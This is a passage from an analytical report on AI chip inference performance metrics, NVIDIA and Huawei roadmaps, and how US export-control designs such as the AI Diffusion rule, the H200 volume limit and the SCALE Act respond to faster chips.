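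The advantage of newer systems grows with the size of the model. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much text per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 system when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 800 gigabytes and fits in the H200 system's 1,128 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes, so it has to be split across multiple H200 servers over slower connections, which probably explains much of the difference.

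Two systems with similar rated speeds can perform very differently. AMD's MI355X is rated slightly faster than NVIDIA's B300 at 16 bits. On AgentPerf, a test from the research firm Artificial Analysis, an eight-chip MI355X system ran 3,551 agents per megawatt while a GB300 rack ran 91,507, according to Forkast. The 26-fold gap probably overstates AMD's disadvantage, because Artificial Analysis set up the MI355X system and AMD might have tuned it better.

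### Epoch AI's inference index

In November, Epoch AI's Jason Li introduced the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to combine these effects into one number per chip (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). The index uses a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links to estimate how much AI agent work the chip can do on a fixed set of tasks, expressed in GB300-equivalents.

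Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for this work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. The benchmarks above support a capacity gain of roughly this size. On AgentPerf, the GB300 rack ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s did. The comparison is loose because it is per megawatt rather than per chip, and because its baseline is the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

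Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data to estimate that capacity grew 4.6-fold over the year for agent work and 2.6-fold in 8-bit compute. More chips and higher rated speeds raised both measures. Capacity for agent work grew faster because buyers shifted toward systems with more memory and better links. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%.

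We can't assume that this gap in growth rates will continue every year, because there is a limit to how much a change in the mix of chips can raise inference capacity relative to rated compute. If the gap did continue, the ratio of inference capacity to rated compute would grow by a factor of 1.77 a year (4.6 ÷ 2.6), or about tenfold over four years.

A simplified stock of H100s and GB300s shows how the effect fades. By Epoch AI's estimates, a GB300 has ten times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100 (25 ÷ 2.5). If GB300s provide 38% of the stock's compute at the start of a year and all the compute added that year, 2.6-fold growth in compute raises inference capacity 4.6-fold, the same increase Epoch AI found. The same growth in compute the next year raises inference capacity only about threefold, because GB300s already provide most of the stock's compute. The real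 stock has many more kinds of chips, and Rubin could widen the gap again.

The index also has a narrower purpose than rated compute, because its fixed tasks represent agents and it does not measure training, where arithmetic matters more. A different mix of model sizes, context lengths or response speeds would change the ranking of chips. The index comes from a model of chip performance, so errors in that model affect every result. It is probably a better guide than TPP for projecting how many agents a country could run, but a projection of training capacity should still start from arithmetic speed in the number format that developers use.

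### NVIDIA's claims for Rubin

NVIDIA says Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training. Both figures are ratios of rated 4-bit speeds, but the fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed. When both chips are rated at their sparse speeds, Rubin is 2.5 times as fast.

Measured gains for agent work are larger than the fivefold gain NVIDIA claimed. NVIDIA submitted Rubin results to MLPerf Endpoints, a new test that measures speed at different numbers of simultaneous requests. Across three models, Rubin produced 5 to 10 times as much text per kilowatt as the GB300 rack. The table shows NVIDIA's comparison on Kimi K3, where both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

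| | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the test | 48 | 32 | |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 | |
| Power, kilowatts | 60 | 101 | |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11 |

The relevant gain is 28 times for a buyer under a quota on the number of chips and 11 times for a buyer short of electricity. Rubin's total processing performance (TPP) is only about 2.3 times the GB300's. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin results when NVIDIA published them.

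The required response speed helps explain how a moderately faster chip can serve so many more users. At 50 tokens per second, a system has 20 milliseconds to produce each token. Suppose an older system spends 18 of them on work that does not depend on the number of users, such as reading weights, which leaves 2 for processing the users' contexts. A system 2.5 times as fast finishes the fixed work in 7.2 milliseconds and has 12.8 left. It also processes each context 2.5 times as fast, so it can serve 16 times as many users. If the fixed work took the older system only 4 milliseconds, the newer one could serve 2.9 times as many.

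A stricter speed requirement can therefore produce a much larger ratio. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported NVIDIA's measurement that Rubin produced up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received 160 tokens per second. The test used AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and was introduced that month in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The 30-fold gain describes a demanding case, so projections should not use it as an average.

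The useful speed of even a single Rubin system depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies reports that with 1,536 simultaneous requests, a system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 for each user, and one response in ten took more than nine seconds to begin. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring "goodput", the number of requests per second that a system completes within set time limits.

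These tests do not check the 3.5-fold claim for training. Arithmetic speed usually limits the large calculations in training, so the gain over the GB200 should depend mainly on which number format developers use. The rated gain is 3.5 times at 8 bits but only 1.6 times at 16 bits.

### Algorithms as a multiplier

In its wider sense, effective compute is a product of hardware and algorithms:

**Effective compute = useful hardware compute × algorithmic efficiency**

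The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is hard to estimate. Many estimates start from the falling price of AI services, which also reflects better chips, better software and changes in sellers' profits.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu tracked the price of the same model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, the decline was only about 10% a year.

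Over four years, Zhu's quality-adjusted rate compounds to a 19-fold fall in price, while even the lowest Epoch AI rate compounds to a fall of more than 6,500-fold. Zhu's index covers the wider market, whereas Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching particular milestones.

Zhu's result also depends on how he measures quality. When he left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6 each year or about seven over four years. He also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models used more reasoning tokens on each one.

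Hardware accounts for part of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar equals 0.40 log points. Subtracting this from Zhu's 0.73 leaves very roughly 0.33, or a 1.4-fold gain each year from algorithms and everything else. A forecaster who multiplies the fall in prices by growth in hardware would count the hardware gain twice, because prices already include it. Prices of finished models are also weak evidence of how quickly training is becoming more efficient, so a projection of training needs a separate estimate.

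### Software gains under a cap

Buyers under a cap can use many of the same software improvements as everyone else, because developers often publish their methods and some release whole models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and the Qwen models in the tests above all come from Chinese companies, so a country subject to export limits can also make algorithmic progress of its own.

Better software can raise the output of chips that a country already has. NVIDIA raised the GB300's output on one model 2.7-fold in six months through software alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Extra storage can help too. WEKA and Nebius ran coding agents on a server with eight B300s and found that it spent 60% of its context processing on text it had already processed. Saving the earlier results in shared storage raised output per chip 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies.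 WEKA sells storage systems, so it has an interest in this result, but the method shows that a cap on chips does not determine how much work they can do.

Other improvements depend on features that only newer chips have. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported 4-bit arithmetic only since 2024. Hopper chips can store weights in 4 bits to save memory, but must convert them to a longer format before multiplying. At 8 bits, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200. If developers learned to train equally good models at 4 bits, the B300's advantage would rise to 7.1 times (14,000 ÷ 1,979) without a change in the chips.

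Software gains therefore change the projected ratio of effective compute between two countries only if one country gains more than the other. Suppose algorithms double the useful output of new chips every year. After four years, a country with a fixed stock of those chips would have 16 times as much effective compute. If a country with a fixed stock of older chips received the same gains, the ratio between the two would stay the same. If its gains were only 1.41-fold a year because some methods did not run well on its chips, its effective compute would rise fourfold, and the ratio would grow by a factor of four.

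Developers under a cap can reduce this disadvantage by designing models for the chips they have. For example, a smaller model that fits in one H200 server avoids the slow connections that limit Kimi K3. Tests that run the same very large model on old and new systems may therefore overstate how much useful work a capped country loses, although a smaller model may be less capable.

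## How each kind of cap responds to faster or slower chips

If NVIDIA's next chip is twice as fast as expected, a compute cap may let a country import twice as much compute, the same amount or less. The outcome depends on what the cap counts and on whether a forecaster measures the country's compute in absolute terms or relative to American compute, which faster chips usually also raise. Since January 2025, US officials and legislators have adopted or proposed fixed totals, limits on each chip, limits on the number of chips, shares of American compute and a peg to the best Chinese chip. Most of their rules and bills combine several of these.

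### A fixed total

The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse their requests. Each country in between could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, or twice that if its government gave the US certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration revoked the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it, according to Steptoe.

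Dividing 790 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a country could have bought. The last two columns compare the combined speed of those chips with that of the H100s.

| Chip | Packages within 790 million TPP | Combined 8-bit speed | Combined 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 100% | 100% |
| B200 | 21,900 | 100% | 100% |
| B300 | 14,100 | 64% | 64% |
| Rubin | 5,600 | 100% | 46% |

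From the H100 to Rubin, the number of chips falls by 89% while the combined TPP stays the same. The compute available for a particular task can still change. Rubins would give the country less than half as much 16-bit speed as H100s, but newer chips would help with AI agents. The quota would buy about 13,200 GB300s, which could run 6.6 times as many agents as 49,900 H100s, according to Epoch AI's inference index.

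*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), converted the quota into future chips before anyone knew Rubin's final speed. CSIS assumed that performance doubles every 1.9 years and estimated that the quota would allow about 6,370 of the chips available in 2027. That implies a TPP of about 124,000 per chip, which Rubin exceeded a year early. The quota would allow about 5,600 chips in 2027 if the best chip still had Rubin's TPP, or 2,800 if NVIDIA shipped the four-die Rubin Ultra. CSIS warned that NVIDIA's gains could be larger or smaller than projected and could come earlier or later. None of this changes the quota's total of 790 million TPP, so a forecaster who needs only a country's rated compute under such a quota can largely ignore NVIDIA's roadmap.

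The country's share of world compute does depend on the roadmap. In late 2025 the quota equalled about 0.33% of the just over 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. If world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the share would fall to about 0.05% by late 2027. If slower chips reduced that growth to 2-fold a year, the share would fall to about 0.08%.

Companies from the middle group could apply for separate, larger quotas if they met strict security requirements. Each company's limit in a country rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. According to Steptoe, BIS intended these limits to keep the infrastructure of middle-group countries at least 12 months, or one generation, behind the leaders. BIS therefore had to guess how fast the leaders would advance. The 2026 limit equals about 30,500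 Rubins, and the 2027 limit equals about 36,200 Rubins or 18,100 four-die Rubin Ultras.

BIS also exempted small purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. Buyers of rack-scale systems could not always use the full allowance. One Rubin rack has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so a buyer could import two and leave a quarter of the allowance unused. A Kyber rack with 144 four-die Rubin Ultras would have had a TPP of 40.3 million, so the exemption would not have covered even one.

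BIS set no country quotas beyond 2027. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the agency said a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability. It declined to set later amounts because national security requirements, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. Chip progress is only part of that explanation, but it would have made a 2030 quota hard to choose, because BIS could have fixed an amount of compute in advance without knowing whether it would be generous or negligible by then.

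### A limit on each chip and on volume

Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications to export advanced chips to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS previously presumed that it would deny such applications. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits.

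BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. A slower version of Rubin designed for China therefore wouldn't qualify. The H200 remains the best NVIDIA chip that China can buy under this policy, however fast NVIDIA's new chips become.

Exporters must also keep their shipments of each chip to China within a volume limit:

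**Export limit = 0.5 × total US purchases of the same chip**

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated this limit in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). It started with Epoch AI's estimate that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips and judged that about two million were H200s. It assumed that American customers had bought 85% of those, or 1.7 million, which gives an export limit of 850,000. Including AMD's MI325X raises the limit to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If BIS also licensed H100s and every other eligible chip, CNAS estimates that China could import 2.3 million.

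The 85% share is probably the weakest part of the estimate. CNAS based it on where AI supercomputers were located in early 2025, and those supercomputers contained many kinds of chips. If American customers bought only 70% of the H200s, the limit would be 700,000. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also gives about 890,000, but the two organisations may have used the same data.

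A faster new generation of chips can lower this limit. American customers moved to Blackwell in early 2025, so their total purchases of H200s have hardly grown since. If Blackwell had arrived a year later and they had bought another million H200s in the meantime, China's limit would have been 500,000 chips higher. Slower NVIDIA progress would have raised China's limit both in absolute terms and relative to American compute.

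NVIDIA's progress could also make export licences easier to obtain. Exporters must certify that shipments to China do not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that they can do this credibly, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same TSMC process and packaging, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. As American customers move to Rubin, which uses a newer process, they should need less capacity on the older one, though packaging and memory could remain a problem.

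The full allowance of 890,000 H200s would be large for China. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. IAPS estimates that imports at the limit would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. But 890,000 H200s equal only about 100,000 Rubins by TPP. Assuming a Rubin rack costs $5 million to $7 million, NVIDIA sold two to three times that many Rubins in its first quarter of volume shipments.

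China has bought far fewer H200s than the rule allows. The US government approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company, but by late August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. That omission alone is weak evidence about future sales, because NVIDIA had also forecast no such revenue in August, when *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments.

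At an illustrative $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 69,000 to 96,000 H200s. NVIDIA said sales in the previous quarter made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, so they could add at most about 36,000 more. The total would be roughly 8–15% of the limit.

Beijing's policy may explain part of the shortfall. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. A projection that assumes China will import its full allowance could therefore be too high by a factor of six or more, even if it forecasts NVIDIA's chips perfectly.

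### A number of chips

A draft rule for worldwide exports, which the Commerce Department discussed in 2026, set its thresholds in numbers of GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a fast approval process for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. Larger purchases would need authorisation before the buyer could apply for a licence. A single company installing 200,000 or more in one country would also have to commit to investing in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances.

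The draft had no legal force. The Commerce Department confirmed only that the government was discussing how to formalise its approach to recent chip agreements in the Middle East, and it rejected any return to the AI Diffusion rule.

The effect of faster chips depends on whether "1,000 GB300s" means 1,000 chips or an equivalent amount of compute. A thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of 60 million, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents. If the limit allowed any 1,000 chips, a buyer could choose Rubins and get 8,800 H100-equivalents. If it allowed 60 million TPP, the buyer could import only about 430 Rubins, enough for five full racks. Tom's Hardware describes the steps as "tied to computing capacity", which suggests an equivalent amount, in which case the limit would work like a small fixed total.

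A literal count gives buyers a reason to choose the largest package available. A thousand four-die Rubin Ultras would provide 17,700 H100-equivalents, twice as many as a thousand two-die ones. NVIDIA would also have more reason to add dies to each package. A count avoids this problem if it applies to only one model, as with the US approvals of up to 100,000 H200s per Chinese company.

The proposed investment requirement would limit spending instead of chips. Under its recent licences, the United Arab Emirates must invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on its own. That roughly doubles the cost of compute for a buyer with a fixed budget. If performance per dollar doubled, the amount of compute the buyer could afford would also double.

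### A share of American compute

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), proposed keeping China's total compute at or below 10% of the American total. China's total would include both Chinese-made and imported chips.

China's remaining room for imports under such a limit is:

**Room for imports = s × U − D**

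U is American compute, s is the permitted share and D is the compute China already has, including from chips it has made itself. Because the formula subtracts two numbers that may be close together, a modest error in either can greatly change the result.

As a rough illustration, if three-quarters of the world's compute in late 2025 was in the United States, the American total was about 11 million H100-equivalents. Steptoe wrote in 2025 that China had about a tenth as much, or 1.1 million, which would already be at the 10% limit. If American compute grew 2.6-fold over the next year and China added 400,000 H100-equivalents from its own factories, China's limit would rise to about 2.9 million and its stock to 1.5 million, so it could import 1.4 million. If American compute only doubled, the American total would be 23% lower and China could import half as much, or 700,000.

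Faster NVIDIA chips raise this limit by increasing American compute, although older chips delay the effect. In a year when compute grows 2.6-fold, new chips make up about 62% of the year-end stock. If those chips were twice as fast as expected, the American total would be 62% larger than projected, and so would China's limit.

The American total is also hard to measure. Moolenaar's letter says that US companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, nearly as many as the number of H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted from all the major makers over several years. The letter's number probably includes many weaker chips, so the government would have to choose a unit and a minimum chip size before it could calculate 10% of the total.

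Moolenaar later included a stricter share limit in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It would direct officials to presume denial of any export that would raise the combined total for China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran, above 5% of American AI hardware. Officials would apply the test separately to processing power, memory and connections between chips.

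These tests can give different answers. Suppose the United States had 10 million B300s and China had 890,000 H200s and nothing else. Because memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than TPP, China would have 2.5% of American compute by TPP but 5.3% by memory bandwidth, and it would fail the memory test.

### A peg to Chinese chips

The SCALE Act would tie the limit on each chip to Chinese manufacturing. American companies could export a chip only if its performance was at most 110% that of the best chip China makes in large numbers. A Chinese chip would count only if Chinese factories made enough of it to meet at least 25% of yearly demand for AI hardware from China and the other listed countries. Moolenaar introduced the bill in April 2026. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsors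 and no action since the bill was introduced.

Under this design, Huawei's progress determines the best chip that China can buy. CNAS's production estimates imply that Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP, or roughly 12,000. The TPP limit would then be about 13,200, too low for the H200. CNAS assumed that Huawei's newer 910D would have about the same TPP as the H100. If Huawei made enough of them, the TPP limit would rise to about 17,400 and the H200 would meet it, though it would still have to meet the limits on memory and connections. NVIDIA could double the speed of its newest chip without changing any of these limits.

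The production test could matter more than the 110% figure. CNAS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that China would make 300,000 910Cs in 2026 and a Bloomberg estimate of 600,000, plus 100,000 910Ds. If demand were two million chips, the 910C would pass the 25% test under Bloomberg's estimate but fail it under SemiAnalysis's. If no Chinese chip passed, American officials would have to deny all exports of AI hardware to the listed countries, including chips slower than the 910C.

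Other parts of the bill would make the total compute China could import depend on NVIDIA's progress. The 5% share test depends on American compute. Exporters would also have to show that the combined TPP of the hardware they sent to the listed countries was no more than half that of the same hardware shipped to American customers. If officials applied that test to each model separately, a chip designed only for China would have a limit of zero because it would have no American sales. Companies could then export only models that Americans had also bought, probably older ones.

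### Rented chips and the December defence bill

Chinese companies can use NVIDIA chips abroad without importing them. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If ByteDance used all of it for Blackwell racks drawing 130 kilowatts each, and cooling used no extra power, it would have about 350,000 GB200s, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as much rated compute as China's entire H200 allowance. The comparison is rough because ByteDance may use part of the capacity for other equipment.

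A cap on imports does not count computing capacity that Chinese companies rent remotely. A lease for a fixed number of megawatts can provide more compute when a new chip generation performs more operations per watt, even if the import limit stays the same. The SCALE Act would include remotely available chips in China's total. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a separate US rule has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A projection made before that date may have treated rented chips as unrestricted, while one made now needs an assumption about how many licences BIS will grant.

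Congress may add further limits. A senior House Republican released an annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days of its release. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites a former White House official who said the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licensing rule for remote access.

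The bill includes the Overwatch Act, Senator Jim Banks's proposal to write the January limits into law. According to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), the act would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for at least 18 months. If the bill passes around the end of 2026, the 18 months would end around mid-2028, shortly before NVIDIA plans to launch Feynman. A projection to 2030 therefore needs a separate assumption about the rules after that.

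The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in the version Banks introduced in April, set a TPP limit of 21,000 for existing chips and 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. NVIDIA's specialised LP30, with a TPP of about 9,600, would be restricted, while the faster H200 would not. A forecaster would therefore need to know when a chip was first marketed as well as its speed.

That version also included a density test to stop companies from avoiding the TPP limit with smaller chips. Halving a chip's silicon halves its TPP but leaves its performance density unchanged. The H200's density is about 19, just below the bill's limit of 21, whereas the B300's is about 35. Even if NVIDIA shrank the B300 until its TPP was well below 21,000, the chip would still fail the density test.

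### The debate over automatic updates

Supporters of automatic updates argue that fixed limits soon become outdated. The H100's TPP was 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800, and Rubin's is 29 times the threshold. When BIS announced the January 2026 rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the rule's thresholds are fixed, so officials have to amend the rule to change them.

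Moolenaar argues that a formula would also make policy more predictable. In *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), his committee, the House Select Committee on China, promises regular assessments and clear thresholds. Exporters would know how officials set each year's limit and would depend less on political decisions, but they still wouldn't know the limit several years ahead. A company planning a data centre for 2029 might prefer a published quota, even a strict one, to a formula that depends on Huawei's output in 2028.

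What a cap is tied to matters as much as whether it is updated. Moolenaar's 2025 letter opposed tying limits to American technology, such as by allowing China to buy America's fourth-best chip. By TPP, the H200 is fourth among NVIDIA's main models, behind Rubin, the B300 and the B200. Under that rule, a faster Rubin Ultra would move the B200 into fourth place and raise the permitted TPP from about 15,800 to 36,000, even if Chinese chips had not improved. The SCALE Act avoids this effect on individual chips, but its 5% test would still let China's total compute grow with American compute.

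The main practical objection is poor data. CNAS's two sources for Chinese production imply about 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, a 2.4-fold difference. A government might have better information, but outside forecasters couldn't easily check it. Overestimating Chinese performance in one year could also raise the limit on individual chips for many years, because the SCALE Act would prevent officials from lowering the limit unless they told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it.

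Automatic updates can also rely on outdated measures. The SCALE Act would not let officials change its performance measures until two years after their first assessment. NVIDIA could release a new generation in that time. If the company raised only 4-bit speed, as it did with the B300, officials would have to keep using a measure that overstated the improvement for developers who work at 8 bits. The original Overwatch Act would have delayed changes to its thresholds until two years after the government submitted a national AI strategy.

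The AI Diffusion rule did have one automatic update, but it applied to model weights, not chips. The rule controlled closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted those that used less compute than officials thought necessary to match the best open model. The threshold could therefore rise whenever a developer released a sufficiently capable open model. Officials could observe such a release directly, which is much easier than estimating the total number of chips in a country.

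The deeper disagreement is about whether a cap should preserve an American lead or keep a country from gaining particular capabilities. A share limit suits the first purpose because if American compute doubles, China is allowed to double its own, and the ratio stays the same. But China can then train larger models. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 49,900 H100s would take about 59 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and twice as many would take about 29 days.

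A fixed total limits absolute compute and lets the American lead grow. CNAS makes this argument about the H200 policy, saying a widening lead would reduce the security harm from exports but not remove it. Better algorithms weaken even a fixed limit, so a government that wants to restrict a particular capability would have to lower the total over time. None of these designs does that automatically.

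### The effect of a doubling in chip performance

In the table's scenario, NVIDIA's newest chips are twice as fast as expected, American customers buy the same number and eventually replace all their older chips, and the country under the cap uses its full allowance. American compute then doubles. Each row shows the effect of one limit by itself, although the SCALE Act combines several.

| Design | Example and status | Absolute compute allowed | Relative to American compute | Number of chips allowed |
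|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | AI Diffusion rule, revoked in 2025 | Unchanged | Halves | Halves for the newest chips |
| Limit on each chip and on volume | January 2026 rule, in force | Unchanged, or lower if Americans stop buying older chips sooner | Halves, or falls further | Unchanged, or lower, for older chips |
| Number of chips | 2026 draft, if it counted packages of any model | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
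| Share of American compute | Moolenaar's 10% proposal and the SCALE Act's 5% test | Doubles | Unchanged | Imports of the newest chips rise if the country already has other compute |
| Peg to Chinese chips | SCALE Act's 110% limit, not law | Unchanged per chip | Halves per chip | The peg sets no number |
| Peg to NVIDIA's best chips | The approach Moolenaar opposed | Doubles per chip once the faster models set the limit | Unchanged per chip | The peg sets no number |

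## Published projections and the NVIDIA roadmaps they assumed

In December 2025, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, projected in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the gap would widen to 17 times by the second half of 2027. He argued that this was a reason to keep export controls. Feith (2026), another former official, cited the 17-fold projection to a Senate committee in June 2026 and said the gap was then five to eight times.

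### The Council on Foreign Relations comparison

McGuire compared the TPP of the best chip each company sold or planned to sell. He then multiplied each chip's TPP by an estimate of production to compare the companies' total output.

The fivefold gap roughly matches the TPP ratio between the two companies' best chips at the time. NVIDIA's B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, had 4.7 times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists at 12,032.

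The 17-fold gap almost certainly uses the four-die Rubin Ultra. NVIDIA's March 2025 roadmap scheduled that chip for the second half of 2027, with a TPP of about 280,000. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027, with a 4-bit speed of 4 petaflops, which gives a TPP of 16,000. The ratio of the two TPPs is 17.5. The ordinary Rubin is a less likely basis because it would not have been NVIDIA's best chip in late 2027 under that roadmap, although dividing its TPP by the 910C's also gives about 17 if its 50 petaflops are wrongly counted as dense. In 2026, Epoch AI also projected a 17.5-fold gap for 2027.

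Earlier that autumn, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire had given a higher figure, saying that NVIDIA's late-2027 chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. That implies a TPP of about 416,000 for Rubin Ultra, roughly what its 4-bit inference speed would give if that speed were for dense computation. The drop from 26 to 17 therefore probably comes from reading the same specifications differently.

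If NVIDIA ships the reported two-die Rubin Ultra instead, the TPP falls to about 140,000 and the gap narrows to 8.8 times. A one-year delay to the four-die version would give the same result for late 2027, because the ordinary Rubin would still be NVIDIA's best chip.

Huawei also changed its plans in September 2026, splitting the Ascend 960 into two chips, the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960PR's planned 4-bit speed is 8 petaflops, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that this is double what observers had expected. If the figure is for dense computation, the chip's TPP would be 32,000.

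| NVIDIA's best chip in late 2027 | Lead over the Ascend 960 as first planned | Lead over the Ascend 960PR |
|---|---|---|
| Four-die Rubin Ultra, on time | 17.5 times | 8.8 times |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra | 8.8 times | 4.4 times |
| Rubin, if the four-die version is a year late | 8.8 times | 4.4 times |

The two changes together would cut the projected gap to a quarter of its size, slightly below its 2025 level. The 4.4-fold gap may understate NVIDIA's lead. If the 960PR is no faster at 8 bits than the 960DT, which is planned to reach 2 petaflops, Rubin would still be 8.8 times as fast in that format.

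The ratio also depends heavily on when NVIDIA and Huawei release their chips. Rubin has 11.6 times the TPP of the 910C and 17.5 times that of the newer but weaker Ascend 950, so by the second measure the gap projected for 2027 arrived a year early. If the 960DT launches on schedule in early 2027, the lead over Huawei's best chip would shrink to 8.8 times. Each figure is valid, but a forecaster extrapolating from two of them could get very different rates of change depending on which two they chose.

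### Huawei's roadmap and output

The table combines Huawei's plans from several announcements. TPP is calculated from the speeds they give.

| Chip | Available or planned | TPP, approx. | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
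| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 before the September 2026 revision | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | Not published |

Even if Huawei meets every target, the Ascend 980 will have a lower TPP in 2029 than Rubin had in 2026. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail NVIDIA's by three to four years until at least 2030.

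The 950 is weaker than the 910C because Huawei reduced its two main dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks the company did this to get more working chips from each wafer. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the process used for Rubin.

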